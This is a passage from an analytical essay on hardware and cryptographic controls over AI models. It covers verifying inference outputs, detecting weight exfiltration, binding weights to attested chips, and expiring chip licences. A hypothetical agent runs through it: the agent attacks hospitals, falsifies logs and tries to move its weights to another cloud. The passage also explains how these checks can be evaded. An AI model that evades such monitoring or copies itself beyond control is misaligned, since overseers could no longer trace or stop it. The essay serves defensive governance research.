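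*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares a model's internal values instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether it gets nearly the same values. This is much faster than generating the text because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. Between honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 values differed noticeably in size, even when the GPUs, software and way of splitting the model differed. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 values, and swapping in a different model changed at least 125. With the threshold set at 38 differing values, the method made no mistakes in the team's own tests.

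Those tests used clearly different models. Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes from fine-tuning are "significantly harder" to detect. The operator also has to produce the fingerprints, and can cheat by generating text with a small model and then running that text through the large one to get valid fingerprints.

DiFR closes this loophole by checking the choice of words. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them and knows which token should have won. If the operator returned token *p* where the verifier would have chosen *v*, the method measures the gap

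δ = (*s*ᵥ + *T* · *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₚ + *T* · *g*ₚ)

where *s* is the model's score for a token, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. The gap is zero when the two tokens agree. A gap of 0.01 suggests that rounding tipped a near-tie, whereas a gap of 3 is hard to explain that way. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with what honest machines produce.

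Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's short-term memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the operator and verifier used different types of GPU, the smallest changes were indistinguishable from ordinary noise for one of the three models. The main tests covered compression, wrong seeds, wrong temperatures and bugs in choosing tokens, so the results may not apply to fine-tuning.

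Even honest machines produce some mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured four models in October and found mismatches on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. Because answers are long, between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that a machine is dishonest. The rate varied so much from one model and server to another that the researchers recommend calibrating each deployment separately.

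Re-running can also help protect model weights from theft. Someone who has taken over a server could smuggle the weights out by hiding them in the word choices of ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose copying answers as they leave and re-running a sample on a separate trusted server. They calculate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. The arrangement is attractive for tracing because the trusted server relies only on the suspect machine's output, the inputs and the seeds, not on what the machine reports about itself.

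None of these methods alone can show which chip produced an answer. A match shows that a certain model could have produced the text, but any machine with that model could have run it. Linking the answer to a chip takes further evidence, such as a gateway log or a signature from an attested machine.

### Guessing the chip from its answers

The rounding differences that make verification harder also carry a little information about the hardware. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang and Foerster (2024) trained classifiers to recognise the type of GPU from a model's outputs. The classifiers were right 83.9% to 100% of the time with full access to the model. Without it, they were up to three times as accurate as random guessing.

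*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that is meant to identify the serving program, one of its main components and the hardware, using only a chat window. The investigator sends prompts chosen to exercise different parts of the serving software and trains a classifier on replies from known systems. The method requires the investigator to know already which model is answering and what its hidden instructions are, but the model's identity is usually what a tracer is trying to find out.

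Both methods identify the type of chip but reveal little about which individual chip was used, because every H100 with the same software rounds in the same way. Knowing the type could still expose a false claim, for example if a company says its model runs on permitted older chips but the replies look like those of a newer generation.

### Records of how a model was trained

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes recording where a model's weights came from. (Chinchilla was a large language model from DeepMind.) Firmware on each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the weights in its memory and log a hash of it. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and periodic full copies of the weights. Inspectors would later pick some chips, read their logs and ask the developer to account for each hash. To check the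 account, they would re-run a few stretches of training from one saved copy to the next and see whether they got nearly the same weights.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a hidden training run used a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors picked *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one chip used in the run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run that used 1% of the chips, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance. This assumes that the chips took snapshots often enough to catch the run. It also assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips, which is why Shavit also wanted to monitor the supply chain.

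The log is small, at 48 bytes per SHA-384 hash, but the transcript is much larger. A thousand saved copies of a one-terabyte model fill a petabyte, and re-running training exactly also requires the optimiser's working numbers, which can take several times as much space as the weights.

Later work has filled in parts of the scheme. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for ways to catch a developer who submits a false transcript. One of their checks relies on a model fitting data it has just seen slightly better than other data, so a saved copy should show traces of the batch that supposedly came before it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed the rounding problem by computing at higher precision and recording how to round the doubtful cases. This let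 different types of GPU reproduce training exactly, but their largest model had 117 million weights, several thousand times fewer than the trillion-weight example. Ansari still ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the twenty mechanisms in the survey.

Unlike the other methods, transcripts show when one model was derived from another. A transcript of a fine-tuning run starts with the original model's weights and ends with the fine-tuned model's, so it links the two files even though their hashes are unrelated.

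### What is left when the operator refuses

Most of these methods depend on help from the party under investigation.

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| GPU counters | Whether the chip is training a model | Honest readings |
| Power sensor | Whether the chip is training a model | Access to the building |
| Attested workload | Which exact file is on which chips | Use of the approved software |
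| TOPLOC | Whether a known model processed a text | Fingerprints, inputs and the weights |
| DiFR | Whether a known model wrote a text | Seeds, inputs and the weights |
| Chip type from answers | The type of GPU | A chance to send prompts |
| Training transcript | Which model descends from which | Full records and chips that keep logs |

The verifier in the TOPLOC and DiFR rows can get the weights elsewhere if anyone can download the model or if the verifier developed it.

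If the operator refuses to share seeds, a verifier can measure how unlikely each token is under its own copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues call this a reasonable fallback but say that it takes 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some deviations. It is also easy to fool. In one of their tests, an operator running a compressed model adjusted the temperature until its tokens were, on average, as unlikely as the original model's, and detection fell to nearly chance. For open models, the verifier can instead request answers at temperature zero, where the seed doesn't matter. Karvonen and colleagues also describe tests that compare large numbers of replies statistically. All of these methods require query access to the model, which the operator of a secret model won't provide.

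An inspector who can run programs on the chip but trusts neither the chip nor the server can also measure delays in computing and in reaching memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines these delays, which change when a GPU is busy or its memory is full. They can suggest that a supposedly idle chip is working, but they are even less useful than power readings for identifying the model.

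If an operator refuses all access, outsiders can observe only the site's electricity use and heat. A utility can see how much power a building uses, but Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Outsiders can therefore tell that a large amount of computing is going on, but very little about what it is. Finding out more takes a search warrant, a treaty inspection or an informant.

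### Recognising the fine-tuned agent

The firm in the running case rents 32 H100s in four servers. If its model has a trillion 8-bit weights, the firm can run two instances, each spread over two servers. An investigator who uses the gateway log to trace a connection from a hospital to one virtual machine has therefore found only half an instance and must still find the other half.

Signals from outside would look normal, because the firm leased the chips to run a model and they are running one. A power sensor or the server's own power readings might reveal that the agent had started to retrain itself, since these machines should only be answering requests. But in both tests, the hardest disguise to detect was training a small adapter in between other work.

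The developer can't recognise the agent by its hash if the firm changed the base weights. If the firm instead used an adapter and kept it in a separate file, the base weights would still match the developer's records. The hash would then prove that the licensed model was on those machines, but not that it carried out the attack.

The hospital may have the commands that the agent sent, but to reproduce them a verifier needs the seed, the fine-tuned weights and all the input the model had received up to that point. That input is in logs that the agent has been falsifying.

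In this case, though, the firm was deceived and is probably willing to help. It should still have the file that its fine-tuning produced, perhaps on a storage system that the agent never reached. The neocloud can copy the virtual machines' disks without relying on any software running inside them. If the disks aren't encrypted, comparing the file's hash with those of the files on the disks takes minutes. A match would tie the firm's model to these virtual machines, and the neocloud's assignment records would tie the machines to 32 serial numbers.

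If the hashes differ, the agent may have altered or compressed its weights, but someone with both files can compare them number by number. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, and rounding to 4 bits preserves the overall pattern, so a descendant should resemble its parent far more closely than an unrelated model. The developer could use the same comparison to confirm that the model came from one of its own. This is ordinary forensic work on a copied disk and requires no special chip features.

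Hash matching can find copies of a model only on disks that investigators can reach. If the agent has placed a copy with another cloud provider under another name, matching would find it only if that provider checked the files its customers load.

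## Binding a model to chosen chips

Binding is an attempt to make a model's weights work only on chips the developer has named or approved, so that a thief who copies the file cannot use it on any other machine. The developer sets this up before any theft, whereas a hash helps an investigator find a copy after someone has made it.

A developer can bind a model to chosen chips in two ways. The first, called key release, is to encrypt the weights and give the key only to machines that pass attestation. The second is to train the network to give correct answers only when the chip supplies a secret. Companies already sell products built on key release, while the second method still appears mostly in research papers.

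### Named chips, approved chips and one owner's chips

The narrowest binding ties a model to individual chips. The developer keeps a list of device identifiers and releases the key only to the chips on that list. For a large model, the list always has several entries because one copy is spread over several chips.

A looser binding accepts any chip of a given type in an approved state, such as any H100 with current firmware, debugging switched off and the right software in the virtual machine that feeds it. This suits a cloud company because it can use any spare chip that qualifies, but a smuggled H100 in the same state would also qualify.

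A developer can also bind a model to all the chips that one owner has. Because an attestation report doesn't name the owner, the owner has to register its chips or use its own key to sign for each one. Somebody also has to remove chips from the register when the owner sells them.

| The key goes to | Besides the encrypted file, a thief needs | When a chip fails |
|---|---|---|
| Named chips | Control of those chips | The developer adds the replacement to its list |
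| Any chip in an approved state | Any genuine chip of that type | Nothing changes |
| One owner's chips | Control of the owner's machines, or its signing key | The owner registers the replacement |

One study found that about 0.45% of GPUs are replaced each year. At that rate, a cloud with 10,000 GPUs replaces about 45 a year, or nearly one a week, while a customer with 32 replaces one about every seven years. Under the strictest binding, a new chip cannot run the model until the developer has listed it. Registering a few spares in advance removes most of the delay, so chip failures are only a minor problem for binding.

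### Key release, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, gives a reference design. It assumes that the developer, the user and the company that owns the machines don't trust each other. Combined with the attestation checks on the GPU, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts that key with a second one, which stays in a key service, a server that stores keys and checks requests to use them. The encrypted weights can now sit on ordinary storage.
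2. The operator starts a loader, a small program that reads and runs the weights, inside a confidential virtual machine. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it, and one loader can serve many models.
3. The loader creates a temporary key pair in protected memory. It sends the key service attestation evidence that covers its own hash, the state of the processor and GPUs, a nonce and the temporary public key.
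4. The key service verifies this evidence and then applies the developer's policy, which might list the permitted loaders and device identifiers.
5. If everything passes, the service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Programs on the host can carry this message but can't read it.
6. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted channel.

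NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes much the same sequence for proprietary models on a customer's servers. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the two sides attest to each other before the key is transferred.

The size of the weights slightly complicates encryption. AES-GCM, a standard cipher, can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a one-terabyte model has to be split into at least 15 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights can exceed limits of this sort.

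Key release can also produce a record of which models are on which chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, and each entry would show which loader, on which chips, received the key to which file. This log would come close to the missing table of models and chips, and it wouldn't rely on the operator's honesty if the attestation is genuine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cautions that attestation often leaves out the model version, but giving every version its own key would mostly solve this. The log would then show which version a machine could read, though not what the machine did with it.

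### Who can override the key service

A developer can put its key service in one of three places. The easiest is the cloud company's own key-management product, which may already be able to check attestation reports. However, an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit one policy and decrypt them. The cloud company could in principle do the same.

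The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine. The cloud company then has no policy to edit, but the developer has to write the attestation checks itself, and a mistake in them could let an impostor through. The third option is to put the key service inside the protected area too, so that the key never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND report on securing weights as effectively requiring this for the most dangerous models, although this is hard on some current systems because their protected area has no permanent storage. They also suggest keeping the key service for such models offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

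Attackers can also exploit old software that the policy still allows. If a developer releases a new loader to fix a flaw but forgets to remove the old one from the policy, an attacker can start the old loader on genuine hardware, pass every check, receive the key and use the flaw to read the weights.

### Refusing to renew

To withdraw permission, the developer changes the policy so that the key service refuses the next request. On most systems, that request may not come for a long time. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a model that loaded its weights in March could still be running in June even if the developer changed the policy in April.

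To make a refusal take effect sooner, the developer can write the loader to erase the weights from memory unless it gets fresh approval at set intervals, which amounts to a lease. A copy that renewed just before the refusal runs for another full lease, so a shorter lease stops rogue copies sooner, but an outage of the key service that outlasts the lease also stops every honest customer. A one-hour lease would stop a rogue copy within an hour, but a two-hour fault at the developer could shut down a hospital's model. The loader also needs a clock that the machine's owner can't slow down or turn back.

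A lapsed lease stops one model and leaves the chip free to run others, unlike an operating licence for the chip itself.

Binding a model to chosen chips doesn't require a way to withdraw permission to run it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that weights leave a chip only in encrypted form, readable only by specific other chips. One suggested use is giving another state irrevocable, private access to a model that it can run but can't copy or modify. A state that feared being cut off would probably insist on such terms.

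### What companies have built

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for GPUs with their own cryptographic identity, so that only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt the model weights. The company described the technology as nascent and its success as "far from given". In an undated job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, OpenAI sought someone to align hardware with its trusted-computing requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic may run their models on protected hardware, but neither documents doing so, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September.

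Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a small trusted loader runs on its own virtual machine. The rest of the serving software, which changes often, can only send it requests. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a build server has signed. An intruder in the rest of the system could therefore use the model but couldn't read the weights. The design gives weaker protection against whoever runs the data centre, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. In the meantime, Anthropic relied on its computing suppliers to secure the buildings and hypervisors. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage, and a year later *OpenPcc* (2026) still described it as a high-level design.

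A developer that uses several makers' chips has to bind its model on all of them, or a thief will target the chips with the weakest protection. In the newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic runs models on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.

Frontier models have begun to move into customers' own buildings. Google started offering Gemini this way in 2025, on NVIDIA Blackwell servers with confidential computing, which NVIDIA said protects both the model and the customer's data. Amazon and Anthropic followed with Claude in December 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. The customer supplies the site, power and network links, and Amazon installs and runs the machines. Wheatley reports a promise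 that neither Amazon nor Anthropic can see the customer's data. Customers reach Claude through an Amazon programming interface, so honest ones have no need to handle the weights. But a customer who opened a server in its own building would test the hardware's protection much harder than a hacker could.

Much of what companies sell as confidential AI protects only the customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a product that keeps a customer's data from cloud providers and from Cohere, which developed the model. The hardware is similar, but the product doesn't by itself stop a customer from copying a model.

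In late 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a confidential-computing company, demonstrated the opposite arrangement, in which a developer leased a model to an operator it didn't trust. The operator could run the model in a protected area but couldn't copy it, and the developer kept control over its use. The demonstration was a proof of concept rather than a service for frontier models.

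OPAQUE, another confidential-computing company, released a more general version in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine meets conditions that the developer has signed, and lets the developer withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite of 91 checks is much weaker evidence, because it uses made-up attestation data and does not verify the GPU's signatures. The standard is still a preview for developers.

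The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, fairly describes the underlying technology as adding significant defence but having known vulnerabilities and lacking security certifications. A developer can reasonably use key release against hackers and curious administrators, but should be more careful about sending its best model to a customer who might attack the hardware.

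### Networks that need a secret to compute

Key release has an unavoidable weakness because the weights must be readable in memory while the model runs. A second family of methods tries to make even readable weights useless without the right chip.

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed the best-known version, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in 2020. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs *x* by its weights *w*, adds up the results and applies a simple function *f*, which often turns negative totals into zero. In HPNN the chip also holds a secret key, and each locked neuron uses one bit of it, *k*, which is 0 or 1:

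output = *f*((−1)ᵏ · Σ *wx*)

If *k* is 1, the chip flips the sign of the total. If the total is 3, for example, a chip with the key turns it into −3 and passes on zero, while a chip without the key passes on 3, and errors like this build up from layer to layer. The developer trains the network with the key in place, so that the weights depend on the flips, and can then publish the weights openly. In the team's tests on small image classifiers, accuracy without the key fell by 73 to 80 percentage points. The image sets had ten categories, so a classifier that had been right about 90% of the time did little better than guessing without the key. The team also reported that the lock held when an attacker tried to repair the network by fine-tuning it.

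Others later attacked locks of this type with more success. An attacker who has the published weights and can send questions to one working chip can work out the key part by part, by comparing the chip's answers with predictions. If every authorised chip holds the same key, one success unlocks the published model for everyone. The lock also needs extra circuits in the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, so nobody could add it to the H100s already in use.

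DeepAttest, which Chen, Fu and colleagues published in 2019, restricts a device to approved networks. It is sometimes grouped with HPNN, which does the reverse. The device's maker has a fingerprint trained into the weights of every approved network, and a protected program on the device checks for the fingerprint before letting the network run. This could help a regulator limit what a chip may run, but it wouldn't help a developer whose model had been stolen, because an approved network will still run on any other hardware.

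Locking a model to a chip also requires a way to keep the chip's key secret. A chip can derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences, using a circuit called a physically unclonable function. When some kinds of memory are switched on, for instance, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on small differences between its transistors. The pattern is nearly the same every time on one chip and differs between chips. The chip corrects the few unstable bits and turns the rest into a key. The key disappears when the power goes off, so a thief who takes apart a switched-off chip finds no stored key. Despite the name, researchers have learned to predict the responses of some of these circuits from recorded ones, and one team used laboratory equipment to copy the start-up pattern of one memory chip onto another. If a chip with such a key breaks, the developer only has to re-encrypt the short data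 key for the replacement, not the whole model.

More recent work protects part of a model and leaves most of the computing to an ordinary GPU. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes two examples. DistilLock scrambles a model so that an unprotected GPU can do most of the computing, while a protected area on the processor handles a light authorisation step. TBNet splits a network into a protected branch and an open one, and lets information flow only into the protected branch, which cuts the protected memory it needs by a factor of up to 2.45. Gomes concludes that developers can protect weights on current hardware without purpose-built chips, but this is too optimistic for the largest models. Attackers have broken several partly protected designs by starting from a public model that resembles the hidden one and filling in the protected parts.

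No one appears to have demonstrated any of these locks on a frontier-size model. The image classifiers in the HPNN tests were many thousands of times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. For the next few years, key release will be the practical way to bind a frontier model to chosen chips.

### A rule of one running copy

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposed in April 2026 that the most capable models should have "single-instance semantics". Under the proposal, models trained with more compute than a threshold set roughly at the current frontier "must be bound to attested deployment instances" to prevent unauthorised copying.

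The wording of the rule seems to require only that every copy of a model be authorised and attested. A literal limit of a single instance would make a commercial model almost useless, since popular services run many copies at once. Gomes also says that the proposed rules don't restrict how anyone deploys a model, which is true of a duty to register copies but not of a cap on their number.

To enforce a cap, the key service would have to count running copies by giving each one a lease and refusing new requests once the permitted number of leases was out. If a copy stopped responding, the service couldn't distinguish a crash from a lost connection, so it would have to wait for the lease to run out before allowing a replacement. With a cap of one and a one-hour lease, a crash could leave no copy running for up to an hour.

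The hardware would also have to prevent cloning. Otherwise, an operator could save the state of a virtual machine and resume it twice, running two copies on one lease. Gomes points to two research systems that address this. TALOS ties each running program to one system identifier, which blocks duplicates. Keyfort adds a trusted clock, protection against restoring an old saved state, and a secure way to move a program to another machine.

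TALOS and Keyfort protect programs on ordinary processors, and Keyfort's figure of 0.7 seconds for a move applies to at most 16 kilobytes of data. The keys and counters that have to move would fit within that limit, and the new machine could load the weights of a one-terabyte model from an encrypted file. But the conversations in progress can take up many gigabytes, and the state of a large model is spread over a dozen or more GPUs that would all have to move together. Neither system shows how to do that.

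Even if perfectly enforced, the rule would be better at stopping a model from spreading to unknown machines than at limiting how much it does on known ones. A single instance can handle many conversations at once, so an agent could run dozens of tasks in parallel without a second copy of its weights.

### How a bound model gets loose

A single unencrypted copy of the model's weights permanently defeats the binding, however secure the encrypted file is. That copy could be an old backup, a researcher's working copy or the output of the training run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies once the encrypted version is ready. For the most dangerous models, they raise the possibility of doing the whole training run in a protected area, so that even the developer never holds unencrypted weights.

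A forged attestation does much more damage here than in tracing. In tracing, a chip's false report about its identity misleads the verifier until someone discovers it, and an accurate check can then correct the record. When a model is bound to chips, a false report can cause the key service to release the key to the weights, and revoking the key later cannot recover a copy that has already been made. A thief can also store the encrypted weights in case someone later steals the key or breaks the cipher.

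A model can't be bound to chosen chips once its weights have been available for anyone to download. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Gomes also accepts that older chips will stay outside any scheme for years, and compares this with the slow phase-out of leaded petrol. The comparison works for the total amount of uncontrolled computing, which would shrink as old chips wore out, but less well for a single dangerous model, because someone will always have the seven old H100s needed to hold a trillion weights at 4 bits each.

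A customer can also copy what a model does without copying its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models made by fine-tuning other companies' open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. The smaller models were weaker than R1 but much better at reasoning than they had been before fine-tuning. An imitation has its own weights, which the original developer's key doesn't cover. Limiting the number of questions would slow this copying, but a customer running a busy service has a legitimate reason to ask millions.

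Finally, binding restricts only where a model runs, so an agent on approved chips with a valid lease can still break into a hospital's computer network.

### If the developer had kept the key

In the case of the agent on the leased servers, the developer gave the firm readable weights and had no control over them afterwards. If the developer had sent encrypted weights and kept the key, the firm would have fine-tuned the model in a protected area, which would have encrypted the result under the developer's key too.

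The firm's two instances occupy four virtual machines, so the developer's log would show four approved requests and the identifiers of 32 GPUs. Once the neocloud had traced the hospital's attacker to a server, it could send the serial numbers to the developer, who would need only minutes to match them against the log. This would work even though fine-tuning had changed every hash.

The developer could then refuse to renew. With a 24-hour lease, both copies would stop within a day. If the loader requested a key only at start-up, the agent could keep running until the machines were restarted, but the neocloud could restart all four. Each loader would then request the key again, and the developer would refuse. The two companies could do this without the cooperation of the agent or the firm.

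The agent also couldn't take its model with it. It could send questions to the loader but couldn't read the weights, so a new account at another cloud would give it computing power but no copy of its model to run. It could still copy its notes and stolen passwords there and continue with a model that anyone can download, though probably less skilfully.

All this depends on someone telling the developer about the attacks. The renewals would have looked normal to the developer for weeks, because an agent attacking hospitals requests its key in the same way as one doing the accounts. The firm would also have had to agree, when it signed the licence, that the developer could shut down the firm's product at a day's notice.

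## Making a chip's permission to run expire

A developer that keeps the key to a model's weights can refuse to renew permission to run that model. An operating licence applies the same idea to the chip. The chip needs a signed permission that expires, and without a new one it stops or slows down, whatever model it holds.

If a chip's permission to run expires, the chip stops when no renewal arrives, so its owner gains nothing by blocking messages. The owner also can't forge a renewal without the private key of the authoriser, the body that signs licences. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. By contrast, an owner can block a stop command by unplugging the network cable or filtering the command out, and a smuggler can keep the servers in a shielded room that nobody else knows about. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded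 Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that no "off" signal can reliably reach chips like these.

Expiring permissions burden even honest owners, who need renewals for as long as the chip works, while a stop command affects nobody until somebody sends it.

### A licence that firmware checks

Researchers at CNAS and at RAND, a US research organisation, described offline licensing in January 2024. The chip needs no live connection, because the licence is a small file that someone can carry in on a memory stick. In April 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) worked out a minimal version that a chipmaker might deliver as a firmware update.

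The file names one chip, gives a licence number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The example in the paper grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. The chip handles it like this:

1. Secure boot checks the firmware, which contains the authoriser's public key.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks the signature, that the licence names this chip, that the allowance makes sense and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
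3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute anything.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip is on. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The design relies on three features that good chips tend to already have: a check that the chipmaker signed the firmware, a block on going back to older firmware, and permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions the first two. Blocking older firmware requires some permanent memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 has all three.

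It is less clear how much of that memory is free. The safest place to record used licences is a row of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and there may be only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses would cover less than two years of weekly licences. Switching the chip off also wipes whatever is left on the meter, so each restart uses another licence. The authoriser could issue longer licences, or the chip could request permission with a fresh nonce every time it starts, which needs no fuses but leaves the chip unusable until a reply arrives.

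In RAND's gentler version, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its performance. At that speed, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 17 minutes. This would make a model nearly useless for live work but might let an honest owner save a job in progress. A smuggler with 10,000 lapsed chips would still have the equivalent of 100 working ones. The nearest commercial precedent for this scheme is Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to switch on features already built into a processor.

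### One check to defeat

An attacker can't alter a licence without invalidating its signature, so the best target is the firmware that checks it. The attacker might tamper with the meter, find a way to use the chip without the check, or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree.

A flaw in a signed firmware release would be worse, because software attacks are easy to copy. An owner who stayed on the flawed version could run the chips indefinitely without new licences. A thief who stole the chipmaker's signing key could do the same by signing their own firmware, and one who stole the authoriser's key could issue licences. To guard against the latter, Petrie proposes requiring several signatures on each licence, for instance from two thirds of a group of regulators.

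In 2021 NVIDIA began limiting how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie expects licensing to be easier to build than that limit, because the chip doesn't have to recognise what kind of work it is doing. But the limit is a discouraging precedent for security. Within weeks NVIDIA itself had published a test driver that lifted it on one card, and in May 2022 a mining company released software that removed it on most of the others.

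Owners can also stockpile licences. If the authoriser issues a year of weekly licences in advance, the chip can run for that year without further approval. The authoriser can ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before sending more, but NVIDIA's current attestation report has no field for that.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. That seems right, as licensing would stop a reseller with a warehouse of diverted servers, at least until somebody published a workaround. Periodic authorisation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has the similarly modest aim of reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, rather than achieving perfect security.

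### Ten thousand small locks

Petrie's later design tries to avoid relying on a single check. The chipmaker would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each does a simple but necessary job and works only with current permission. For example, a block at a junction might send data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address. If a few of these junctions stop working, the computation comes out wrong.

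When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a nonce from electrical noise, and a controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them out through the owner to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation the block permits. The public key for the check is wired into the silicon, so the chip contains no secret that an attacker could extract. (The disadvantage is that nobody can change the key on a finished chip if a thief steals its private partner. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches.)

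The circuits are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks then need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The paper's estimate that about 10 kilobytes of nonces must leave the building is less careful. A 128-bit nonce takes up 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would produce 160. The difference is trivial for an ordinary network, but some data centres have no outside connection because their owners fear leaks. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard could not tell 160 kilobytes of nonces from the same amount of stolen passwords in encrypted form.

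If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed twice a day, the authoriser would also have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. Servers can do that, but the authoriser would presumably want to keep its private key in specialised secure devices and would need quite a few of them.

### Who the blocks are meant to stop

The main opponent in Petrie's threat model is a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion and good hardware engineers, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that physically possesses the chips and may have had people inside the company that designed them.

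Attackers can sometimes make a chip skip a check by disturbing its voltage or hitting it with a laser at the right instant. This is unreliable against one circuit and much harder against thousands, especially if they check at random times. Engineers can also rewire a chip with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits microscopic amounts of material. But the transistors on the latest chips are smaller than most of these machines can resolve, and Petrie would put the lock's transistors right beside the ones that do useful work, so that a slip of the beam would ruin the chip. A laboratory that succeeded would have to repeat the work for each additional chip.

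Having thousands of copies doesn't protect against a design mistake, because every copy would contain it. An error in the signature check, or a computation path the designers forgot to guard, would let an attacker bypass all 10,000 copies. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block, including one that uses no cryptography. This block is given 10,000 secret bits at the factory, which the authoriser also knows. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain their values. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper who had recorded everything would know at most half of the secret. For a new nonce, that would typically leave 25 bits to guess, or about 34 million (2²⁵) possibilities. If the block takes a second to check each guess, trying them all would take a little over a year.

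That calculation assumes monthly licences and few restarts over five years. A chip that restarted every week would use up its 100 licences in two years, and each further licence would reveal more of the secret.

So far this is only a design on paper, and Petrie presents no manufactured chip, simulation or attack test. Adding thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's work. Ansari adds that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them. The idea is still the most interesting of the licensing proposals, because it takes up so little of the chip and its defence doesn't depend on keeping an attacker outside a protective boundary.

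### A processor that checks more than on and off

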